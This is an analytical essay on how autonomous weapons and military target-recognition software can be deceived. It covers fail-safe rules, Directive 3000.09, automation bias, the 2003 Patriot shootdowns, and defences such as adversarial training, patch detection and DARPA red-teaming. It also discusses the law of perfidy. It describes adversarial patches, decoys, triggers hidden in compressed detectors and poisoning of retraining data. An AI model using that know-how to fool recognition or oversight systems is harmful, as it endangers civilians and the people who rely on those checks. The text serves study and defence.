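Only the first response is designed to fail safe. A crew can give Britain's Brimstone missile an area to search, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no target there. Israel's Harpy drone, which homes on radar transmissions, also destroys itself if it finds no radar before its flight ends. Its successor, the Harop, has a camera and a radio link, so an operator can call off its dive and send it back to circling.

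A weapon needs a working link to query an operator, and jamming may cut that link. The designers then need a second rule for what the weapon does when it receives no reply.

Continuing to search looks harmless but can turn a miss into a wrong engagement. If the software mistakes each civilian vehicle for a target with probability f, the chance that it accepts at least one of n vehicles is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

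If f is 1 percent and errors are independent, a weapon that passes ten civilian cars before finding a military truck has about a 10 percent chance of attacking a car first. If paint hides that truck and the weapon passes 40 more cars, the chance rises to about 40 percent.

Flying to the last known position makes sense against stationary targets. Newer versions of the American HARM, a missile that homes on radar transmissions, use satellite navigation to reach a radar after its crew has switched it off. But a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 83 metres in five seconds, and the vehicle behind it may by then be at the last known position.

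On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British naval group. British warships released chaff, strips of metallised material that return false radar echoes. By the usual account, the chaff drew the missiles away from the warships, but the missiles kept searching for a target and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies for the British force. Twelve men died. The *Atlantic Conveyor* had no chaff of its own, and a neutral ship in the same place would have been just as exposed.

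### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 revision as the latest. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In July the law and policy site Just Security described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it and replaced the 2023 provisions.

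Those provisions require a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing", which are the first two responses in the table. The directive does not name the other three, but a weapon could keep searching as long as it stayed within its limits. Attacking the next best match would be hard to justify under the rule unless the commander had also meant to attack objects of that kind.

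Paul Scharre compared the 2023 text with the 2012 original for the think tank CNAS (2023). He found that the current rule is broader, because the original limited only the time of an engagement. But he calls the new requirement for testing and training softer, since these once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

The abort rule works well against hiding. Suppose a drone has 30 minutes to find tanks in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. If paint lowers the score of the only tank below the threshold, the drone finds nothing before time runs out and must stop or request instructions. But if it finds an inflatable tank after 12 minutes and gives it a score of 0.93, the rule isn't triggered, because the drone is within its area and time limits and is apparently attacking what its commander wanted. The same happens if it labels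 a civilian lorry as a tank. Designers could also require a minimum confidence score, but that would not have helped in the Air Force test in which the software reported 90 percent confidence and was right a quarter of the time.

The directive does address deception in its definition of "failure", which lists spoofing and decoys among the causes, alongside human error and faulty code. It defines an "unintended engagement" as an attack on anyone or anything that the commander or operator did not mean to hit, and the term also covers unacceptable collateral damage. A miss is therefore a failure but not an unintended engagement. Hitting an empty dummy is arguably an unintended engagement, even if nobody is hurt.

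The Department of Defense wants the risk of unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels" but gives no number, and it adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the department's directive also leaves unclear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is and who decides.

### Which weapons get a senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that there are plans to test it against an enemy's countermeasures. Before the weapon enters service, they also check that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. An approved weapon needs a new review if the Pentagon judges that the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those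 considered before, so a new kind of camouflage could trigger one. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review.

Weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator are exempt from the senior review but must still follow the terminate-or-ask rule. They include homing missiles that lock on after launch, for which the directive relies on tactics to make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. This is easier with a warship at sea than with a truck on a road full of civilian cars.

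Another exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only equipment and an operator supervises them. Air-defence systems seem most likely to qualify, and they also leave the operator the least time to intervene.

Britain's rule is more general. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Preset limits would allow a weapon to search alone inside a fixed area, but they have the same weakness as the American rule, because a convincing decoy inside the area violates none of them.

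### Approval, monitoring and what happens in practice

The Pentagon's plans may change what the operator does. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that completely autonomous systems may become necessary. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be consistent with the doctrine, which concerns the future.

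A strike that needs an operator's approval does not happen while the operator is distracted, but one that the operator only monitors goes ahead unless somebody stops it. A distracted operator may therefore let a wrong strike through when only monitoring.

An abort rule inside the weapon also cannot catch an error made earlier. If software labels a school bus as a missile launcher and an officer approves the strike, a missile flying to those coordinates does not try to recognise the target, so nothing triggers an abort. CSIS argues that armed forces should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive already covers part of this chain, because its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes systems that identify targets and present them to operators.

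Written rules also depend on the people who build the systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office asked ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a sign of careful work. But three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, when an enemy starts to change its camouflage. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The survey also measured compliance with a 2021 memo on responsible AI, while Directive 3000.09 has its own monitoring requirement for weapons.

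### What an operator can and cannot correct

An operator who reviews detections can delete a false target but cannot add a truck that never appeared on the list. If the detector has recall r and the operator wrongly rejects a share q of the real targets, the recall after review is

r(1 − q),

which can never exceed r. Review can raise precision, however. In the earlier invented example of a road with painted military trucks, the detector's lowered threshold produced a list of 16 military and 49 civilian vehicles and missed four military ones. The table shows what is left after an operator reviews that list, assuming that the operator also rejects a tenth of the real targets by mistake.

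| Share of civilian vehicles the operator rejects | Military vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 50% | 14.4 | 24.5 | 37% |
| 80% | 14.4 | 9.8 | 60% |
| 95% | 14.4 | 2.5 | 85% |

A careful operator removes most of the danger from the lower threshold. But even an operator who rejects 95 percent of the civilian vehicles still approves two or three of them, and the software's four missed trucks remain undetected in every row. Somebody would have to look through the 935 vehicles the software did not report to find them. A random check of 100 of those vehicles would find, on average, fewer than one of the missed trucks.

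Human review is also a better safeguard against computed patterns than against traditional decoys and disguises. A person looking at a car with a computed sticker on its roof still sees a car, whatever label the software gives it. But an inflatable tank may fool the operator as well as the software, especially if they work from the same blurred image.

### Rejecting a false report under time pressure

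Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task that required them to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others worked without it. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges were correct and in plain view.

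For target recognition, the first result suggests that an operator who can see the full video may still overlook what the software leaves unmarked, so showing the operator more only partly solves the problem of misses. The second suggests that people let many false reports through. An operator who rejected only 35 percent of the civilian vehicles in the example would approve about 32 of the 49. However, the participants were students reading gauges, with no lives at stake, so these rates may not apply to trained soldiers.

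*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment closer to the military task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on what the software can do could therefore make operators trust it too readily, unless they also practise spotting its errors.

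### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents involving Patriot, an American air-defence system, show how a wrong label got past a trained crew in the Iraq War. Patriot's radar tracks flying objects, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path, not by pictures. Like the operators of image-recognition systems, its operators have to decide whether to trust a label.

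On 23 March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing its two crew members. In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew therefore believed the object was heading for them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

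The battery's crew had two ways to check the label, and neither worked. The system sent the aircraft a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but no answer came. The board thought the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power. The battery had also not loaded one of the sets of codes. The crew could have asked others with a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery depended on a neighbouring unit's links.

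The board also criticised the classification rules as too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world when the crew needed to recognise only those that Iraq might have. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

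On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system's largely automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks, but Patriot had engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. With so few real targets, if the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles for nine real ones, and only 69 percent of its missile reports would be right. The two fatal errors amount to one in about 20,500 flights.

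The Defense Science Board called for better identification of friendly aircraft, a shared picture of the airspace and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. Giving operators more control would reverse the emphasis on speed. A crew that waits 20 seconds for a second classification may avoid shooting down a friendly jet, but it may lose its own radar if the target is a real missile.

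Both Patriot accidents show each step from a wrong label to a wrong engagement. Nobody was trying to deceive the system in either case, so the accidents do not measure the effect of an attack on recognition software. However, an enemy who could produce the same wrong label on purpose would benefit from the same short deadline and missing checks.

### After a wrong strike

The people under threat may be the first to react. On 24 March 2003, the day after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a HARM missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The radar's mistaken lock had nearly led two units to kill each other, even though they belonged to the same coalition and could establish the facts afterwards.

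Human operators can also introduce the kind of error they are there to catch. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Iran rejected the American claim that the shootdown was a mistake and took the case to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. The shootdown did not widen the war. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that July, and some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision because Iranian leaders saw it as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them.

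KJZZ reports a general warning from researchers that unpredictable AI weapons could quickly escalate wars. There is no documented case of deceived recognition software escalating a war. Deception would make a mistaken attack harder to explain, because the side that fired would have to persuade the victim's government that someone else had caused the error. The Department of Defense requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that its own personnel can audit. Investigators might learn from audit records that the software had misidentified a bus as a missile launcher, but a hostile government might not accept records that only the attacker had kept.

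## How serious do defence analysts judge the threat, and what defences do they advise?

Analysts agree that computed patterns can fool recognition software, but disagree about whether an enemy could do this in a war. RAND's assessment, the most reassuring, covers only attacks that hide objects.

### Comiter, RAND and the National Academies

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) judged such attacks cheap and the armed forces vulnerable to them. He wrote that a few pieces of tape can make software misread a stop sign, and that programmers cannot fix the weakness like an ordinary bug because it comes from the way the algorithms learn. An enemy who captures a drone may also capture the model inside it. Military data are expensive to collect, so several systems will probably share them, and one theft would help an enemy design patterns against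 every system trained on them. Comiter also expected an enemy to save a working pattern for a critical moment, so the defender might have no warning before the worst failure.

Comiter proposed "AI security compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules for companies that handle card payments. Users would assess the risk of attack before deploying a system, protect its data and prepare a response plan. Compliance would be compulsory for government systems. His argument draws on academic experiments and on history, such as the inflatable tanks that misled German reconnaissance before D-Day. His example of a stop sign altered with tape is weak evidence about aerial surveillance, because a car sees a sign from a few metres away. In RAND's desert test, printed patches stopped disrupting the software once the drone was above about 30 metres. His warnings about captured drones and shared data don't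 depend on the stop sign example.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND were more reassuring in 2022, concluding that attacks that hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic work implies. They argue that such attacks require too much knowledge and that an enemy has cheaper ways to deceive. RAND and Comiter were partly answering different questions, since Comiter included enemies who steal or corrupt data, whereas the RAND team concentrated on physical attacks.

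RAND's best measurements of simpler deception come from tests on sound recordings. Software identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 percent of the time. A computed disturbance lowered this to 70 percent, ordinary static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the number of sound samples per second lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison is biased towards the simpler methods because the researchers used a computed attack designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. Their camera tests did not compare a patch with a simpler method such as a net.

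The verdict also depends on the mission. The RAND team imagined surveillance of a valuable object by cameras, radar and radio interception, with people checking every reported detection. In its example of a realistic flight, an aircraft at 25,000 feet views the target from 250 kilometres away. A patch would have to be enormous to work at that distance, but an attack drone would view a patch on a truck from a few hundred metres and then from a few metres. And because people check the detections, a false target only wastes their time. RAND's conclusion is therefore little help in judging the risk that an autonomous weapon will mistake a decoy or a civilian car for its target.

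The National Academies committee that advised the US Air Force in 2023 took a middle position. It found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. But it warned that an enemy could develop an attack on a model it could access, then use it against an Air Force system, or could use camouflage without access to any model. It judged the benchmark datasets used in research inadequate for simulating real attacks, and found that little was known about how attacks affect people and software working together.

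The committee therefore recommended that the Air Force test systems with red teams, groups that play the enemy. These teams would simulate both an enemy who stays outside the network and relies on camouflage and one who breaks in. The committee based its findings on published research and information it gathered, and its chapter on these risks reports no attack on a fielded recognition system.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

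Smith and Ingram, of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, partly agree with both Comiter and RAND in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). They write that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in real use. They consider cyber attacks on AI systems more practical, provided the attacker can get into the system. For example, researchers have hidden triggers in object detectors, and these triggers become active only when someone compresses the model to run on a small computer. A drone maker that downloads a public detector and compresses it could install such a trigger itself. The survey draws on published cases and professional experience, and does not estimate how often such attacks would succeed against weapons.

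DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is less certain than RAND. Its page on *SABER*, a current programme, states that nobody has demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, and concludes that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The lack of a demonstration is consistent with RAND's scepticism. But it could also reflect a lack of testing, since the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess deployed systems.

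Analysts who consider decoys, which RAND left for later work, are more worried. They include Bondar, in a 2025 study for CSIS, and, outside the United States, Finabel, which warned the same year about commanders' trust in their intelligence. Neither measured how often a decoy fools recognition software.

### Training a detector on attacks

Adversarial training means showing the detector attacks while it learns. The software computes a pattern that fools the current version, adds the altered picture to the training set with the correct label, adjusts the weights, and then attacks the new version. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

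average of max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where L is the detector's error, x a picture, y its correct label and δ the worst alteration the software can find within set limits.

The training works best against attacks that resemble those it used. RAND, for example, tested its retrained radar detector only against reflectors in the same position as in training. The National Academies found that defences built for known attacks are not effective against novel ones, and that performance often drops as robustness rises. The committee also warned that too much of this training might let an enemy work out from the finished model which attacks it was trained on.

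Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. One of RAND's desert detectors usually takes one to eight hours to train, so training it on the same computer with 100 to 1,000 times as much computing would take between four days and eleven months. An army can shorten this by using more computers, but robust training still conflicts with the advice to retrain quickly.

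Raff and colleagues also calculate when a robust model is worth having. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, attacks make up a share p of its inputs, and robustness costs z in accuracy. If every error is equally costly, the robust model is worthwhile when

z < pA.

If an ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and one input in every 100 is an attack, a robust model is worth using only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points. Most companies are therefore advised against using one. Attacks could be far more frequent in a war. If a fifth of all vehicles carried an adversarial pattern and the ordinary model was 90 percent accurate, an army could accept a loss of up to 18 points.

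This calculation is generous to robust models, because it assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and none against the robust one. If attacks succeed at rates s and s′ instead, the two models break even at

A(1 − ps) = (A − z)(1 − ps′).

With the same wartime figures, the acceptable loss falls from 18 points to 4.7 if the pattern works half the time against the ordinary model and a quarter of the time against the robust one. The result also depends on treating all errors as equally serious. If the robust model recognises more painted trucks but also mistakes more ordinary cars for trucks, its overall accuracy may improve while the danger to civilians increases.

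### Finding the patch itself

A bright patch is conspicuous, so software can search for the patch instead of the vehicle. Van Etten tested this in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* for In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that serves US intelligence agencies. He pasted ten published patches, at random sizes and positions, onto 1,667 satellite image tiles and used the resulting images to train and tune a patch detector. On 1,029 separate test images, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.999 out of 1. If each image contained one patch, the detector made about two errors.

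Van Etten concluded that if software can easily spot such patches, it matters little whether they confuse an aircraft detector. But the software had trained on the same ten patches it had to find, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise new ones. The test also gave the attacker no chance to adapt, and Van Etten left stealthier patches for later work.

In a much larger comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of attack on 11 detectors, using pictures of people. Most of these defences look for a patch, then remove or cover it before the detector processes the image. The table shows AP for people wearing patches, averaged over the detectors and attacks, and the lowest result for any combination.

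| Defence | Average AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | not given | not applicable |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% | 0.07 seconds |
| PAD | 76% | 41% | about 30 seconds |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% | 0.46 seconds |
| SAC | 61% | 21% | 0.04 seconds |

These are large gains, and NutNet is fairly fast. At 0.07 seconds per image, it could process about 14 frames a second, roughly half the rate of ordinary video, though it might run slower on a drone's small computer. PAD is nearly as effective but far too slow for a weapon in flight.

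NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Van Etten measured only how well software locates patches, which is a poor guide to how well the system then finds the object underneath.

In the main comparison, the attacker knew the detector but had not designed the patch to defeat the defence. When Zheng and colleagues let the attacker design patches against the defences too, the patches substantially bypassed existing defences, although complex or randomised ones remained relatively effective. Patches that look like natural pictures were also hard to remove, mainly because they differed from the patches the defences had been trained on. Training on a more varied set of patches raised AP by about 15 points on average. The team also photographed printed patches, but from no more than nine metres away.

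Patch removal is poorly suited to full-body camouflage, because the software might erase the truck along with the pattern. A few defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but only for patches within a size and number fixed in advance. Camouflage covering a whole truck would probably exceed those limits.

A patch finder can still help an analyst, who may ask why somebody has put a strange pattern on a roof. But a weapon that treated every patch as a sign of a military vehicle would be dangerous. An enemy could lay patches on empty ground to waste munitions, and a patch on a civilian car would make that car a target.

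### Running models at several scales

Because patches often work only at a particular apparent size, Zhang and colleagues at RAND advise resizing each image and running detectors trained for different scales. The desert study supports this advice, since shrinking a digital patch slightly stopped it working. But the RAND team did not build the combined system, measure its performance, or test it against a patch designed to defeat all the scales at once. Broad stripes would also survive resizing better than fine texture.

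Smaller copies are cheap to process. Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, so running one model at full, half and quarter size takes

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 ≈ 1.3

times the computing of full size alone. Doubling the width and height takes four times as much. Shrinking also destroys detail. A tank 23 pixels long at full size is only about 6 pixels long at quarter size, where a detector may miss it without any camouflage.

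As with sensor fusion, accepting a detection when any one model reports it makes a truck harder to hide but adds false targets. RAND's proposal leaves conflicting results to an analyst, but a weapon that has lost its radio link cannot send them to one.

### Secret models and spares

RAND advises the Pentagon to hide the details of its models, especially their weights and training data. But RAND's own thumbnail test suggests that secrecy has limited value. Keeping everything secret raised accuracy under attack from 8 to only 18 percent, recovering 10 of the 65 percentage points lost to the attack. Secrecy may help more when the attacker's substitute model is less similar to the real one.

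Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping spare models in case an enemy steals the one in use. The defender divides the training data and trains one model on each part, so each model learns from less data. Against an attacker who knew nothing about the models, three models trained on a third of the data each were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time, which was worse than one secret model trained on all the data.

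The figures imply a rough break-even point. If q is the chance that an enemy steals the single model, its expected accuracy under attack is

8q + 18(1 − q) = 18 − 10q

percent. A spare with 11 percent accuracy does better only if q is above 0.7. Even this assumes that the defender notices the theft, which Comiter thinks may not happen. All these accuracies are also close to the 10 percent that guessing would produce, so the spares would have rescued very little.

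Another option was to scramble the pixels in a secret way before the model processed them. The RAND team reports that this made attacks much less effective whatever the enemy knew about the model, but it reduced accuracy by 20 percent. Any captured drone would also contain the scrambling method. The National Academies suggested studying "battle reserve" models, apparently versions held back for war. These could surprise an enemy who had prepared against the peacetime version, but nobody would have much experience of how they behave in the field.

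### How quickly a defender can respond

Retraining can start only after somebody notices the attack. RAND compares the problem with the contest between radars and countermeasures in the Second World War, when the side that reacted faster gained the advantage.

| Step | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Highly variable |
| Develop a software fix or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Install the software update | Hours |
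| Train personnel | Weeks |

Whether anyone notices an attack depends on luck, on how often people check the software's work, and on statistical alarms. A sudden flood of false targets is easy to see, but a detector that stops finding trucks may look like one watching an empty road. RAND therefore recommends support teams that can identify and respond to attacks quickly. Such teams could stop a pattern that might otherwise work for months, but they could not undo its first use. Comiter expects enemies to save patterns, and an enemy who did so would benefit most from that first use.

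The National Academies point out that retraining on battlefield data also lets the enemy influence what the model learns. For example, if Russia parked striped dummies beside a road and Ukraine's developers labelled them as real trucks, the next detector might be more likely to mistake dummies for trucks. Developers would have to check labels carefully, which would take some of the time they were trying to save.

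### DARPA's programmes on robust recognition

DARPA's GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) programme worked on these defences for several years. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that the programme was winding down and had passed tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise and physical patterns, but he gave no success rates. The programme's budget papers had described earlier defences as brittle and attributed this to weak testing.

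Much of GARD's public output helps other researchers run better tests. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists a test platform called Armory, a software toolbox and a collection of photographs of printed patches. Armory's published baselines include a small set of simulated overhead images, and the results below, from its *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, are for 20 of them. The defence was JPEG compression, used to remove the pattern by discarding fine detail.

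| Attack | Defence | Objects missed | False targets per image | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29% | 3.1 | 3% |
| None | Compression | 43% | 1.7 | 3% |
| Weaker patch | None | 40% | 16.9 | 3% |
| Weaker patch | Compression | 52% | 9.0 | 3% |
| Stronger patch | None | 80% | 56.1 | 1% |

Compression nearly halved the false targets caused by the weaker patch, but it also made the detector miss more objects, whether or not there was an attack. For a weapon that searches alone, fewer false targets could spare bystanders. An analyst looking for a launcher might prefer the undefended detector because it misses fewer objects. There is no result for the stronger patch with compression, because the software could not calculate that attack through the compression step. Compression was a simple reference defence and does not represent the best that GARD produced.

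A threat assessment that considers only hidden objects is incomplete, because the stronger patch also created false targets. It made the detector miss 80 percent of the objects and report 53 extra false targets per image, but hardly ever caused a wrong label. When the detector also received depth measurements, which the attack altered too, the patch still raised misses from 29 to 56 percent and false targets from 2.9 to 29.5 per image.

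SABER, DARPA's current programme, tests complete vehicles instead of isolated models. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for about two years of work, with exercises first against uncrewed ground vehicles and then drones. Bastian told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model, although an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about its targets. It must also consider cameras combined with laser sensors on the ground vehicles and with thermal cameras on the drones. These exercises would test RAND's claims about secrecy and multiple sensors under more realistic conditions.

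The work was under way in February 2026, when Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the programme. DARPA's public description does not yet include results. Bastian's examples of the vehicles' tasks are carrying supplies and evacuating casualties. Even a successful exercise might therefore show that a pattern can stop or divert a vehicle, but not what a deceived weapon would attack.

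## What does the law of war say about deceiving a targeting algorithm?

The law of war allows most of the deceptions described so far. An army may hide its tanks and build dummies, but it may not kill by abusing the protection that the law gives to civilians, medical staff, the wounded and people who surrender. Lawyers disagree about whether an army may use patterns that make only a machine treat a military object as protected. They also disagree about who is responsible when a deceived weapon kills bystanders.

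### Ruses and perfidy

The central rule is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It permits ruses of war, meaning acts that mislead an enemy without abusing legal protection, and lists "camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation" as examples. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary "by resort to perfidy".

An act is perfidious if it invites an adversary's confidence that, under the law of war, he is safe from attack or must not attack, and if the deceiver acts "with intent to betray that confidence". For example, a soldier commits perfidy if he raises a white flag and then shoots the people who come to accept his surrender.

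Perfidy breaches Article 37 only if it leads to death, injury or capture, though commentators disagree on whether a failed attempt also counts. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, gives the example of troops who raise a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. They do not breach Article 37, because they hurt nobody, but they do break a separate rule against any improper use of flags of truce and of emblems such as the red cross. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, point out that Article 37 also does not cover tricks that destroy only a building or a vehicle.

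### A tank, a launcher, a warship and a fishing boat

A computed pattern that hides a tank is camouflage, which the law of war permits as a ruse. If the detector reports nothing, it has not classed the tank as protected. But the pattern might instead make the detector label the tank as a protected object, such as a bus, and the army that painted it usually cannot see which result the enemy's detector gives. The legal researcher Jonathan Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, suggests that intent to abuse the law is easier to establish when an army aims for a protected label than when it only wants the software not to recognise its forces. The striped paint on Russian trucks raises no legal problem either, because armies have no duty to mark land vehicles, though they must not use false markings.

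A dummy launcher is a decoy, which Article 37 names as lawful. It is not perfidy, because it draws an attack rather than leading the enemy to hold back. Other rules cover the danger to people living near it.

A camouflaged warship is a harder case. Norwegian researchers computed patterns that made a classifier label frigates as civilian, although a sailor with binoculars would still recognise a frigate. If the ship only slips past the enemy, it does not breach Article 37, because it harms nobody. If it opens fire on a crew whose software did not target it because of the pattern, it breaches the article only if deceiving software can count as perfidy.

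Customary law at sea complicates the case further. A warship may fly a false flag if it raises its own before opening fire, but it may never pose as a hospital ship, a passenger vessel carrying civilians or certain other protected vessels. Unlike a flag, which a crew can lower in a minute, a painted pattern stays on the hull during the battle. The frigate flies its true flag throughout, which identifies it to people but not to the classifier.

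An attack boat disguised as a fishing vessel comes closest to perfidy, because Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as an example. If the boat reaches a warship because lookouts take its crew for fishermen, and then explodes and kills sailors, the attack appears to meet the three conditions. Henderson and colleagues consider an underwater drone shaped like a fish to be closer to camouflage. The enemy ignores a fish because it seems harmless, and no rule of war protects fish.

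Fishing vessels are not on the list of ships that a warship may never imitate, so the fishing boat's owner could argue that a warship may approach in that disguise if it drops the disguise before attacking. That argument fails if the boat stays disguised until it explodes, and lawyers have not agreed on how to classify uncrewed boats controlled from shore. There is a similar dispute on land. After a bomb in what looked like a civilian vehicle reportedly killed the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in 2008, legal scholars argued over whether disguising a weapon as a civilian object is perfidy.

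### Can anyone betray a machine's confidence?

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential expert guide to the law of cyber warfare, considers a case in which an enemy exploits a pacemaker. In Price's version, the enemy sends malicious code disguised as an update from the manufacturer. The pacemaker accepts the code automatically, which kills its owner, a military official. No human is deceived, though the pacemaker is in a loose sense. Most of the manual's experts considered such a case perfidy, while a minority held that perfidy requires betraying the confidence of a human being.

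Price sides with the minority. He argues that "adversary" in Article 37 must mean people, because nobody can kill or injure an object. Software follows its programming and has no beliefs about legal protection. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime also requires the perpetrator to have invited the confidence of "one or more persons". Price compares targeting systems to passwords. An army may use its enemy's passwords because the enemy is responsible for guarding them, and he thinks the enemy is equally responsible for guarding its computers.

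Price acknowledges the strong objection that the same code causing the same death would count as perfidy if the pacemaker had asked its owner to approve the update. He accepts that this line looks arbitrary, but defends it by arguing that the rule exists to keep communication between people trustworthy, so that a side that wants to surrender can still do so.

*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, a 2026 article by Samuel White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei for the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, takes the opposite view. Its example is a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The defenders' software classifies the convoy as medical and withholds fire, and the convoy then releases attack drones that kill people. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that Article 37 already prohibits this. In their view, software relies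 on a signal of protection if the signal makes it hold fire as the law would require, and the intent to betray that reliance belongs to the people who designed or operated the convoy.

Their best argument is about armies' incentives. The more reliably an army's software avoids targeting ambulances, the more an enemy gains by imitating one. If the law allowed that trick, armies would have a reason to make their software ignore signs of protection, which would put real ambulances at greater risk of attack.

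Two of the three had previously been less certain. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that machines "cannot be fooled into anything", and Velenczei wrote in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) that it was unclear whether an autonomous system could meet the conditions of perfidy.

Price also foresaw the danger to protected people. He warns that armies might loosen their software's standards in response to stickers that a weapon would interpret as a red cross but that people could not see. He proposes extending the ban on misusing emblems to images meant to look like an emblem to a machine. That would close the gap without requiring anyone to decide whether a machine can have confidence, but states would have to adopt it.

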